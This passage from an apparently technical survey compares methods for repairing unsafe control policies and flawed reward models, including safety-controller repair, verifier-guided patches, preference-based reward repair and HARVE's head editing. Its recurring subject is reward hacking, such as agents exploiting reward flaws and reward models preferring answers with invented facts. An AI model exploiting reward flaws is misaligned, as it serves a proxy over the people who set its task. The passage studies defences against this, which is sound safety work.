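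The closest existing methods do not provide the guarantee. HARVE, the head-editing method of Liu and colleagues, removes directions associated with reward hacking from the heads of real reward models, but does not require the edited model to get any particular comparison right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, Malik (2026) trained an agent to adjust the last layer of a toxic-comment classifier by trial and error, rewarding it for accuracy both on ordinary comments and on a test set built to expose bias. Accuracy on ordinary comments fell slightly, from 83.9% to 83.2%, while accuracy on the bias test rose modestly, from 55.4% to 62.5%, leaving more than a third of that test set misclassified.

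## Experiments on control policies repaired directly

Forcing a network to give the right output on each listed input is not enough to make a controller safe. A car already going too fast to stop will hit the obstacle whichever action the repaired network chooses, so the repair has to change what the controller does several steps earlier. Several groups have edited trained control policies to prevent such failures without changing the reward.

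### Learning from a safety controller

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts with a learned policy and a separate safety controller that supervises it. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the safety controller uses a model of the system to check whether some sequence of later actions would still keep the system safe for a fixed number of steps. The controller replaces any action that fails this check with one that passes.

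Pairing a policy with a safety controller is already safe if the model is accurate and a safe action exists, but it is slow. In a driving experiment, the policy took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action and the safety controller took 0.39 seconds, which is 13 times the interval between actions. Safety controllers also tend to be overcautious, and a car can weave as control passes back and forth between the policy and the controller.

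Write $\pi_\theta(x)$ for the action that a policy with weights $\theta$ takes in state $x$, and $\pi^{\text{safe}}(x,u)$ for the action that the safety controller lets through when the policy proposes $u$. Policy repair means finding the weights that make interventions as rare as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi^{\text{safe}}(x,\pi_\theta(x)) \ne \pi_\theta(x)\}\big].$$

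(The printed definition has an equals sign inside the braces, which would make interventions as common as possible and must be a misprint.)

A car that never leaves its parking space would meet this definition perfectly. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a stricter problem, minimally deviating policy repair:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi_\theta(x) \ne \pi_{\theta_0}(x)\}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi^{\text{safe}}(x,\pi_\theta(x)) = \pi_\theta(x)\ \text{ for all } x.$$

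Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights and $d_\theta$ is the distribution of states that the repaired policy visits. The edit is small if the policy rarely departs from its old actions, however much the weights change.

The naive way to repair the policy is supervised learning. The policy runs with the safety controller switched on, and is then trained to reproduce the action actually taken in each state. This repeats until a batch of runs contains no interventions. The method needs neither the original training data nor the reward, but the policy also learns the safety controller's conservative behavior.

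Zhou and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose each of $H$ steps costs between 0 and 1, the original policy is optimal, and the safety controller intervenes in at least one, two or three states of a run with probabilities $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$. The extra cost is then at most

$$\epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \tfrac12\,\epsilon_3 H(H-1).$$

They conclude that the cost can grow with the square of $H$, which overstates the danger. Their system is deterministic, so a run without interventions is identical to a run of the original policy, and a run with interventions can cost at most $H$ more. The extra cost is therefore at most $\epsilon_1 H$, which is still large if interventions are common.

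### Staying close to the original policy

The minimally deviating version starts from the safe trajectories that naive repair produces. It searches for small changes to their states and actions that bring each action closer to what the original policy would have done, while keeping every state safe. It measures closeness by the squared difference between the two policies' actions, summed over the trajectory.

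The difficulty is that this distance depends on the policy's weights, while the safety constraints apply to states. A linear approximation connects them. If the weights change by $\delta\theta$ and the state by $\delta x$, the action changes by

$$\delta u \approx \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\,\delta x + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \theta}\,\delta\theta.$$

The algorithm can thus first solve for better trajectories and then find weights that produce them, for example by training the policy on the new trajectories. Because the approximation may allow an unsafe action, the algorithm runs naive repair again after each update.

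In the first test, an underpowered car had to climb out of a valley. The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average, but it always exceeded a speed limit that Zhou and colleagues had added after training. Naive repair kept the car within the limit but took 89.3 steps. Minimally deviating repair also kept it within the limit and took 84.9 steps, avoiding most of the slowdown.

The second test used a driving simulator. A policy trained on human driving had to hold 8 metres per second around a roundabout with a frictionless patch. Under the original policy, the car skidded out of its lane and stayed out. The safety controller brought it back into the lane, even though the controller relied on a simplified model of the car.

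| Policy on the slippery road | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from mid-lane (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimally deviating repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Both repaired policies returned to the lane without help. The minimally deviating policy stayed closer to the middle of the lane than the safety controller had. Like every policy, it slowed sharply when it lost traction, but its average speed stayed close to the target.

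After the researchers removed the slippery patch, the naively repaired policy still steered inward where the patch had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The minimally deviating policy stayed in its lane.

The evidence for safety is weaker than the evidence for performance. The algorithms collected 20 trajectories per round in the valley and 10 in the driving simulator, and treated a round without interventions as a sign that the policy was safe. If the trajectories are independent, 20 without an intervention rule out only intervention rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence.

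### Searching for failures

Counterexample-guided repair deliberately searches for counterexamples, which are starting states or trajectories on which the policy breaks a safety rule. It then changes the policy to remove the ones it finds and searches again. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* searches over the uncertain parameters of the environment, using earlier results to choose which settings to try next, and then selectively modifies the policy at the points of failure.

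Simulating whole trajectories to test each candidate change takes a lot of computation. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) replaces much of this simulation with a safety critic, a second network that estimates how safe the future will be after a given action. The repair can then use the critic's gradient to choose how to change the policy. It updates both networks together, which makes sense because a critic trained on the old policy's behaviour may be wrong about the new policy's.

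The result is guaranteed to be safe only if the search stops and the verifier is complete, meaning it always finds a counterexample when one exists. The paper leaves evaluation to future work, so it gives no success rate or return to compare with the driving results.

A related method does have measurements. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, train a policy together with a barrier function $B$, which is meant to prove the policy safe. $B$ must be non-negative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. Wherever $B \ge 0$, it must also satisfy

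$$\frac{dB}{dt} + B \ge 0.$$

This condition limits how fast $B$ can fall as it approaches zero, so a trajectory that starts with $B \ge 0$ can't cross into unsafe states. A monitor runs the policy, records states where any condition fails, and adds them to the training data for both networks. It can therefore flag problems before a collision, and it doesn't need the equations of motion.

The repair was tested on a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Before repair, the drone was safe 93.99% of the time. Retraining only on states where it had already become unsafe raised this to 96.61%, and retraining on violations of the barrier conditions raised it to 99.13%.

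However, the repaired barrier function does not prove safety. It was non-negative 100% of the time, even though the drone was in an unsafe state 0.87% of the time. Yu and colleagues say the method guarantees nothing, and they recommend it for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

### Protecting behaviour that already works

Lu and colleagues make preservation a hard requirement. Their algorithm, ISAR, divides the possible starting states into small regions and runs a verifier on each. If the verifier proves that the policy succeeds from every state in a region, ISAR protects that region. It then samples 100 starting states per region and marks a region for repair if the policy fails from any of them.

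ISAR perturbs the network's weights at random and usually keeps changes that improve an objective. Each trajectory has a robustness score, which is positive when the trajectory meets the task's requirements and grows with the margin of success. The objective is the average score in the region under repair plus a constant times the average logarithm of the scores in protected regions. The logarithm falls steeply as a score approaches zero, so changes that bring protected trajectories close to failure sharply reduce the objective. ISAR also rejects any change that makes a protected sample fail, and it runs the verifier again at the end.

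Lu and colleagues tried ISAR on an underwater vehicle that must keep within a set distance of a pipe, and on the car in the valley, this time without a speed limit. They compared it with the same random search without protection.

| | Underwater vehicle, ISAR | Underwater vehicle, no protection | Valley car, ISAR | Valley car, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing regions repaired | 730 of 896 | 730 of 896 | 123 of 523 | 189 of 523 |
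| Verified regions lost | 0 of 141 | 9 of 141 | 0 of 366 | 29 of 366 |
| Verified regions afterwards | 173 | 132 | 469 | 485 |

Protection had no downside on the underwater vehicle. On the valley car, it saved 29 verified regions but left 66 more failing regions unrepaired, so the unprotected search ended with more verified regions in total. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a new failure is than an old one. If operators already know to avoid the failing regions, a new failure in a region they trust could be much worse.

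The protection covers only regions that the verifier could prove safe. On the valley car, the verifier could not prove 11 regions safe, although none of their samples failed. The totals imply that 10 of these regions contained failures after ISAR's repair.

Verification is also slow, even for a network with only two hidden layers of 16 units. Verifying one region of the valley car took about 33 minutes on average, or roughly 490 processor-hours for one pass over all 900 regions, and ISAR needs a pass before the repair and another after it.

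### Local patches with a proof

*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) is a journal article from Lu's group on the same problem and algorithm. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) changes the approach more. Its method, ReachECO, uses the verifier to determine where to intervene and leaves the policy unchanged everywhere else.

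ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. After each step, it computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If the set includes an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action in the cell responsible. If no action there avoids the unsafe state, it goes back a step and looks for an action that leaves a safe path one step longer.

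Fixes for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A solver therefore looks for one assignment of actions that fixes all the failures, favoring actions close to the original ones. Minimal repair is NP-complete even in simple finite games of this kind, so when time runs out, ReachECO accepts a good assignment without proof that the repair is minimal.

If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, no trajectory from the chosen starting set can enter an unsafe state within the certified time. The procedure always stops, though it may return "unknown". It finds a repair if it searches every action, the solver has enough time, and its bounds on the system's motion are tight enough to certify one.

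In a cruise-control task, ReachECO certified all five controllers. Given the states from which a crash was already unavoidable, it changed 8.2% of the policy, compared with 96.9% for fine-tuning the same kind of controller until it passed verification. Without that information, it changed 12.6%. In a steering task, 1,000 simulated runs of the original controller produced no failures, but the verifier couldn't certify it until ReachECO changed 39 cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose.

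This is the strongest guarantee among these methods, but Kresse and colleagues obtained it only for a special class of controller and for systems with few dimensions.

### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What it keeps small | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Difference from the original actions | A safety rule, a model of the system and a safety controller | Nothing beyond the sampled runs |
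| *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* | Loss of performance, if that is the objective of the optimisation | A safety rule and a way to find counterexamples | Safety, if the verifier is complete and the search stops |
| Lu and colleagues | Loss of verified starting regions | A formal task rule, a simulator and a verifier | Success from every region that passes the final check |
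| Kresse and colleagues | Changes of action, approximately | A set of unsafe states, bounds on the system's motion and a cell-based controller | Safety from the whole starting set for the certified time |

None of them minimises the change in weights. ISAR doesn't limit changes in action either, so a protected trajectory may change a lot as long as it still succeeds.

### Training again on the old reward

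The main objection to repairing a policy directly is that the reward stays wrong. If the unsafe action has a higher reward, further training can bring it back. In the drain example, suppose a direct edit makes the dangerous answer a thousandth as likely as the safe one. Training the edited policy to the optimum on the old reward, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the edited policy as the reference, multiplies those odds by 148, making the dangerous answer about a seventh as likely as the safe one. A second round would make it 22 times as likely.

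How much this matters depends on whether the old reward favours the unsafe behaviour. In the cruise-control task, ReachECO's repairs raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so further training on that reward might well leave most of the repair in place. Further training is more of a risk for the speed limit in the valley, because the policy that broke the limit also reached the top sooner.

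Lu and colleagues raise a similar problem with methods that correct a network's outputs without changing its weights. The error stays in the network and returns if someone reuses the network without the correction. ReachECO's patches have this weakness too.

The objection does not apply if nobody trains the policy again. A developer who freezes a controller before deployment benefits from the repair immediately. A certificate also applies only to the controller that the verifier checked, so any later training would require a new check anyway. But a developer who expects to retrain the policy, or to train a new one for the same task, also has to correct the reward.

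## Experiments on rewards repaired in simulated control tasks

Correcting a reward has no effect until a policy is trained on it, but the correction then applies to every later policy trained on that reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired hand-written rewards using simulated comparisons. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repaired a reward model learned from demonstrations, using written rules instead of comparisons. Both studies left the original reward unchanged and applied a separate correction to it.

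### A correction learned from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). The repaired reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{old}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

where $g$ is a neural network. The correction to a whole trajectory $\tau$, written $g(\tau)$, is the discounted sum of $g$ over its steps.

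Because a comparison alone leaves open which of the two scores to move, PBRR adds two penalties to the ordinary cross-entropy loss that favour lowering the worse trajectory. Let $D^+$ be the comparisons that the old reward already ranks correctly and $D^-$ the ones it ranks wrongly. With $\tau_w$ for the preferred trajectory and $\tau_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{old}}+g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2+g(\tau_l)^2\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_w)^2.$$

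The cross-entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ trains the repaired reward to match every comparison. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps $g$ near zero on both trajectories wherever the old reward ranked them correctly, on the assumption that its values there are right. On wrongly ranked pairs, the $\lambda_2$ term penalises changes to the preferred trajectory but not the other, so training mostly lowers the other trajectory's reward. This suits rewards that are set too high for some behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked comparisons accumulate, so the data can eventually override these assumptions.

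In the drain example, if the scores can move freely, gradient descent on the ordinary loss raises the safe score by 0.3 and lowers the dangerous score by 0.3 by the time the safe answer leads by 0.1. This is the smallest Euclidean edit that produces that lead. With $\lambda_2 = 10$, the safe score has risen by only about 0.02 at the same lead, and the dangerous score has fallen by about 0.58. This edit is larger, but it hardly changes the difference between the scores of the safe answer and the refusal.

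Neither loss has a minimum in this example. Widening the preferred trajectory's lead always lowers the cross-entropy, and no penalty discourages pushing the dangerous trajectory's score further down, so the size of the correction depends on when training stops. The penalties also apply only to a trajectory's total, so a correction that raises the reward at one step and lowers it at another by the same discounted amount is not penalised. PBRR therefore favours small corrections in certain places but does not solve for the smallest one.

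### Choosing what to compare

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, samples $k$ trajectories from it and $k$ from a fixed reference policy, and collects a preference for each of the $k^2$ pairs. It then fits a new $g$ to all the comparisons so far. The reference policy can be mediocre, since it serves as a contrast to whatever the flawed reward encourages.

Suppose the reference policy in the drain example always refuses, and the trained policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. In the first round, raters compare the dangerous answer with the refusal and prefer the refusal. PBRR lowers the dangerous answer's score below 0.5 and barely changes the refusal's score. The next policy gives the safe answer. Raters prefer it to the refusal, and the old reward already scores it higher, so the repair is complete without anyone having compared the safe answer with the dangerous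 one.

The ordinary loss could fail here because it would raise the refusal's reward as fast as it lowered the dangerous answer's. Once the refusal led the dangerous answer by more than 0.5, it would also overtake the safe answer, and the policy would start refusing a question that has a good answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw much the same failure in a gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes. Training with the ordinary loss raised the reward for the few tomatoes that the reference policy visited, and the new policy went to those and ignored the others.

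Comparing only with the reference policy can leave errors in the reward uncorrected, which they illustrate with a one-step task. The policy can reach an option that beats the reference option while the old reward undervalues an even better one. Every new comparison then confirms the current ranking, so the policy never tries the better option.

### Four tasks with known flaws

They tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which the hand-written reward leads to reward hacking.

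| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the policy learns | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real governments' measures | 6,241 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Counts the cost of treatment instead of health risk | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
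| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | A sprinkler square makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program that knew the true reward generated the labels in place of people, making errors according to the Bradley-Terry model. It compared full trajectories, except in the insulin task, where the researchers cut each one into three because of memory limits. They avoided short clips because Knox and colleagues had found that a clip's total reward predicts human judgements poorly. The pandemic comparisons involve only 158 trajectories per round, but asking experts for 6,241 judgements about them would still be very expensive.

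Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives. One trains on the uncorrected reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They used the true reward to choose the best form of that penalty, an advantage that PBRR did not have. Two others learn a reward from scratch from comparisons, one with such a penalty and one without. The remaining two learn an additive correction with the ordinary loss, again one with the penalty and one without. A policy trained directly on the true reward served as an upper limit.

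After two rounds, PBRR outperformed all five alternatives in every task except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat them all, and its policies were better than the reference policy in all four tasks. The alternatives were often unstable and sometimes got worse with more comparisons. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the reward function learned from scratch gave the agent credit for entering any tomato square, so the agent stayed on one tomato instead of watering the rest.

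These results came from three independent runs per method, each with a different random seed. Six more seeds for PBRR and the four alternatives that use comparisons showed the same pattern, though the extra runs covered fewer rounds in every task except tomato. PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every task except traffic, which is a lenient test. More reassuringly, none of the alternatives was significantly better than PBRR in any round once comparisons had begun.

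### Which parts of the repair matter

Replacing PBRR's loss with the ordinary one made the results less stable and lowered the return in all four tasks. When the other correction methods used PBRR's loss, they matched its efficiency only in traffic, so both the loss and the choice of comparisons contribute to PBRR's performance. The individual penalties had less consistent effects. Removing either one made no difference in traffic or the tomato task, but removing the $\lambda_1$ term hurt performance more in the pandemic task, and removing the $\lambda_2$ term hurt it more in the insulin task.

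The choice of reference policy mattered surprisingly little. An untrained, randomly initialised one worked about as well, probably because its trajectories still differ from the behaviour the flawed reward encourages. When half of the comparisons were between two trajectories from the current policy, early results got worse in two tasks, although the pandemic policy eventually did better.

PBRR also repaired rewards that were too harsh rather than too generous. When the tomato reward wrongly penalised visiting a third of the tomatoes, PBRR needed more comparisons but still came close to the best possible return. It failed when the old reward was a randomly initialised network, which contained no information about the task. Performance held up when the researchers raised the label noise parameter by 10%, but dropped when they doubled it. Doubling it means that raters who would have labelled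 a pair correctly 90% of the time do so only 75% of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than any policy had trained during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the insulin task, probably because longer training reached behaviour that no comparison had covered. They recommend using the same number of training steps as during the repair. This is practical in a simulator, but a repair that passes its tests can still fail under longer training.

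### What the theorems cover

The full algorithm compares the current policy with the reference unless another pair of policies would be much more informative, in which case it compares that pair instead. The researchers switched this option off in the experiments because finding the most informative pair is intractable for neural rewards. Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 bound the total performance lost during learning, but only if the option is on and a trajectory's return is a linear function of known features.

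Theorem 4.3, which covers the tested version, says that if the best policy for the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. This holds because the previous round compared this policy's trajectories with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward agrees with all the labels. The policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so none of its trajectories has more regret than any reference trajectory. The labels are correct by assumption, so the same is true under the true reward.

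The experiments did not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires error-free labels based on regret, a comparison for every possible pair of trajectories, and training that finds the best policy each time. The simulated labels contained errors and were based on total reward. The theorem's conclusion is also modest, since a policy can be as good as a randomly initialised reference policy and still perform badly, and there is no guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

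### Residual reward models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a correction to an existing reward for a different purpose, which is to teach robots with fewer comparisons. Their reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0(s,a)).$$

The residual $r'$ is a network that takes the old reward's value as one of its inputs. They train it with the standard cross-entropy loss. Their derivation includes a penalty on the squared size of $r'$, which would roughly favour a small edit, but in practice they drop the penalty and use a tanh function to keep $r'$ between −1 and 1. This limits the correction at each step but does not minimise it. The residual can also change the difference in reward between two steps by at most 2, so it could not fully correct a larger error in the old reward. To guard against this, they scale down old rewards whose values vary a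 lot.

The old reward could be a simple hand-written rule, code from GPT-5, or a network trained on demonstrations. The network is the closest to a flawed learned reward model. On a button-pressing task with a robot arm, fine-tuning this network on comparisons stalled at a 20% success rate, while freezing it and adding a residual reached 100%. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to instability when a network switches training objectives. This is a good reason for developers to try adding a separate correction to a learned reward before retraining the whole model.

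Learning a residual also made the method less sensitive to wrong labels. When 10% of the simulated labels on the button task were wrong, the method succeeded 98.8% of the time with a hand-written prior and 46.5% with the demonstration reward, compared with 16.0% for a similar method without a prior. At 15% wrong labels, these rates fell to 46.0%, 28.8% and 2.3%.

In one small test, five human volunteers made 400 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to open a window, and the arm learned faster with the residual than without a prior. The volunteers could see each clip's cumulative reward on the screen, so their judgements were not fully independent of it. They were also teaching a task rather than correcting a dangerous preference.

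This approach did poorly when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it on their four tasks. In the tomato task, both trajectories in each pair came from policies that headed for the sprinkler. The preferred trajectory was the one that passed more tomatoes on the way, so training raised the reward along that route and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robot experiments went better because the old rewards already led the robot towards its goal. That can't be the whole explanation, since Cao and colleagues also reached 100% on the button task with a prior whose sign they had reversed.

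### Local patches on a frozen reward model

Malomgré and Simoens start from a reward model called MoE-GUIDE, which learns from a list of states that demonstrators visited. It contains one to four small networks, called experts, each of which compresses a state into a short vector and then reconstructs the state from that vector. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the state resembles the demonstrations, so the state earns a reward near 1. The researchers want to correct the model because it also gives high rewards to some states unlike any demonstration.

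Their correction, a suppression patch, lowers the reward around one point in the space of compressed vectors, known as the latent space. The reward model's own weights do not change. The patched reward is

$$r_{\text{new}}(s) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,\,r_{\max}]}\big(r_{\text{old}}(s) - \lambda\,S(s)\big),$$

$$S(s) = \min\Big(1,\ \sum_e \alpha_e(s)\sum_{j \in P_e} \eta_j \exp\Big(-\frac{\|z_e(s)-c_j\|^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\Big)\Big).$$

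Here $z_e(s)$ is expert $e$'s compressed vector for the state, $\alpha_e(s)$ is the weight the model gives that expert, and $P_e$ is the expert's set of patches. Patch $j$ has centre $c_j$, strength $\eta_j$ and width $\sigma_j$. Clipping keeps the reward between 0 and its maximum.

For example, take a single expert with $\lambda = 1$ and a patch of strength 0.8 and width 0.5. A state with an old reward of 0.9 gets a new reward of 0.10 if its vector lies at the centre, 0.41 at a distance of 0.5 from it, and 0.89 at a distance of 1.5.

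An automated search finds highly rewarded states that break a rule. For each one, the program places a patch at the state's vector and runs a regression check, which compares suppression before and after the patch on every protected demonstration state:

$$\max_{s \in D}\,\big[S_{\text{after}}(s) - S_{\text{before}}(s)\big] \le 0.$$

No protected state may lose any reward. If one does, the program narrows the patch and tries again, and it rejects the patch if the minimum width also fails. Because a Gaussian never reaches zero, the program treats patch values below 0.001 as zero so that a patch can pass this check.

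The check protects only the individual rewards on its list. The quadratic programme for a reward head is similarly limited to its list of protected comparisons, but it protects the gaps between rewards. The patches are not the smallest possible, because a preset formula sets their strength according to how badly the state breaks the rule, and a weaker patch might often work.

### Effects on performance

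In their main benchmark, Malomgré and Simoens trained simulated robots on the task's usual reward plus the learned reward. The rule flagged any state with a measurement outside the range seen in the demonstrations. The table gives average returns over five seeds, including those for a version that checks the rule at every training step instead of using patches.

| Robot | Unpatched | Patched | Rule checked at every step |
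|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 342 | 341 | 352 |
| Hopper | 3,540 | 3,544 | 3,349 |
| Walker2d | 4,146 | 4,535 | 3,052 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,646 | 11,091 | 9,711 |
| Ant | 3,974 | 4,816 | 2,687 |

The largest gain, on the four-legged Ant, is uncertain. The standard deviations were 1,099 without patches and 594 with them, so the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. The patched column also shows the best variant for each robot. In a separate comparison, all five strictness levels averaged between 3,827 and 3,941 on Ant, slightly below the unpatched model.

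Another variant did even better, at 5,086, by tolerating states slightly outside the demonstrated range. On Swimmer, a variant with at most 1,000 patches and no such tolerance reduced the return from 342 to 36. Malomgré and Simoens think this variant suppressed too many states near the edge of the demonstrations, leaving the robot with little learned reward to follow.

This benchmark measures performance, not safety. A state outside the demonstrated range may be perfectly harmless.

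### Patches compared with checking the rule at every step

Further experiments used rules about conduct and compared patches with what Malomgré and Simoens call runtime enforcement, in which a program checks the rule at each training step and lowers the reward if the agent breaks it. Despite its name, runtime enforcement only changes the reward, as a patch does, whereas the safety controller of Zhou and colleagues blocks actions. Neither patches nor runtime enforcement guarantees that the trained policy will obey the rule.

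In the first of these experiments, eight simulated four-legged agents walked through narrow corridors in both directions. The rules required them to stay away from walls, follow the demonstrated route, keep right and keep their distance from one another. The demonstrated routes mostly stayed clear of the walls and did not favour either side of the corridor. Collisions fell from 1.90 per agent with the patches' weight set to zero to 0.27 with the patches switched on, so the improvement comes from the patches.

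Moderate enforcement of the distance rule raised the success rate from 82% to 90%. Enforcing the lane rule hurt task performance more. At a setting where agents kept to the right 96% of the time, no run reached a 50% success rate.

Malomgré and Simoens then compared throughput (how much of the task the agents completed) at equal collision rates. At 0.90 collisions per agent, throughput was 3.83 with patches, 3.63 with a graded runtime penalty and 3.03 with a penalty based on the formal rule. The gap between patches and the graded penalty is small, and average results shifted by about 4% when the researchers repeated the whole experiment with the same seeds on a different mix of computers. The formal rule achieved the lowest collision rate, 0.21 per agent, but its throughput at that rate was lower than that of the patches at 0.27 collisions per agent.

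A harder test used a version of Ant in which the robot earns reward only when it passes a checkpoint. The rules limited the robot's speed, tilt and how fast its hips move. About 78% of the states used to train the reward model broke at least one limit, so the rules conflicted with the demonstrations as well as with the task.

| Method | Return | Steps that break at least one limit |
|---|---|---|
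| Unpatched | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patches for all three limits | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Strict patches for hip speed only | 3.30 | 70.4% |
| Hard runtime penalty | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Smooth runtime penalty | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patches raised the return, but most violations remained. The hard penalty almost eliminated violations, but its policy barely moves, so the result doesn't show that an agent can obey the limits and still do the task. The smooth penalty had slightly fewer violations and a much higher return, so it is the better of the two penalties.

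These runs are exploratory. Most stopped at about 480,000 to 490,000 of the planned million steps, and the averages over five seeds have no error bars. The agents also started some episodes near demonstrated states, which the main benchmark did not allow.

Results on the ordinary Ant task, which rewards movement at every step, suggest that violation rates can rise again as the agent gets better at the task. Under the hard runtime penalty with all three limits, violations fell to 9.5% early in training but rose again to 29.0% between 400,000 and 600,000 steps. Among policies with returns between 2,500 and 3,500, the violation rate was 63.8% with the hard penalty, 76.9% with patches and 80.9% with neither. Runtime penalties still did better than patches, but by a much smaller margin than on the sparse task.

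Malomgré and Simoens give two reasons for the patches' weak effect on this task. The 1,063 patches for the combined limits noticeably lowered the reward on only 21.4% of the rule-breaking demonstration states, and the task's own reward outweighed the part of the reward that the patches could change.

Patches make more sense when checking a rule is slow. Evaluating the reward model with 800 patches took about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 62 milliseconds for an image classifier and minutes or hours for a human reviewer. A developer could collect the slow judgements once and reuse them throughout training. The experiments used only rules that a program can check almost instantly, so they did not test this advantage.

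### Applying these corrections to a reward learned from comparisons

None of these experiments repairs a reward model that learned a dangerous ranking from human comparisons. PBRR could take such a model as its old reward, because the loss uses only the model's scores. The $\lambda_1$ penalty would be harder to justify, because it is based on the assumption that a correct ranking is a sign that the underlying rewards are right. A model trained on comparisons will rank most of its own training pairs correctly whatever else it has learned. The developer would need new comparisons, preferably including some of the flawed policy's behavior.

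Suppression patches would need some redesign. Clipping the reward at zero makes no sense for Bradley-Terry scores, which have no natural zero. Without the clipping, one could centre a patch on the dangerous answer's internal vector:

$$r_{\text{new}} = w\cdot h - \kappa\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\|h-h_{\text{dangerous}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

In the three-component example of head editing, the safe and dangerous vectors are 2.45 apart and the safe answer needs to gain 0.8. With $\sigma = 1$, a patch of strength $\kappa = 0.84$ achieves this. Unlike an edit to the head, the patch leaves the scores of answers with distant vectors almost unchanged. But if the dangerous answer were reworded so that its vector moved a distance of 3, it would lose only about 1% as much as the original, so the patch might miss it.

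The patches in the experiments worked in spaces of 3 to 10 dimensions, while a language model's internal vector has thousands. A region of the chosen radius contained about 21 test states on average in Ant's 10-dimensional latent space, but only one in the raw 111-dimensional state space. A patch in a language model's full internal space could be similarly narrow. To avoid this, the developer could widen the patch, at the risk of suppressing harmless answers too, or first compress the vectors into fewer dimensions.

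## Experiments on the reward models of language models

In the simulated control tasks, researchers left the flawed reward in place and added a correction to it. Several groups working on language have instead changed the reward model itself. HARVE changes only the reward head. It targets reward hacking rather than danger, and tries to remove preferences for answers that look good but are wrong or misleading.

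### How HARVE edits the head

Liu and colleagues start with pairs of answers to the same question. One answer is good. The other, which they call hacked, contains a flaw that reward models tend to miss, such as an invented court case. They sort the pairs by type of flaw, and HARVE then takes four steps:

1. For each type of flaw, keep only the pairs that fool the model, meaning those in which it scores the hacked answer higher.
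2. In each of these pairs, subtract the good answer's internal vector from the hacked answer's. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $v_k$ for flaw $k$.
3. Find the subspace that these directions span, and the matrix $P$ that projects any vector onto it.
4. Subtract $\alpha$ times the head's projection onto that subspace: $w' = w - \alpha P w$.

Step 1 matters because the model ranks many of the pairs correctly. If the good answer scores higher on average, removing the average direction would remove a correct preference.

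With one type of flaw, the algebra is short. Write $d$ for the average, over the pairs that fooled the model, of the good answer's vector minus the hacked one's. Then $v = -d/|d|$, and

$$w' = w - \alpha\,\frac{w\cdot d}{|d|^2}\,d, \qquad w'\cdot d = (1-\alpha)\,w\cdot d = (\alpha-1)\,|w\cdot d|.$$

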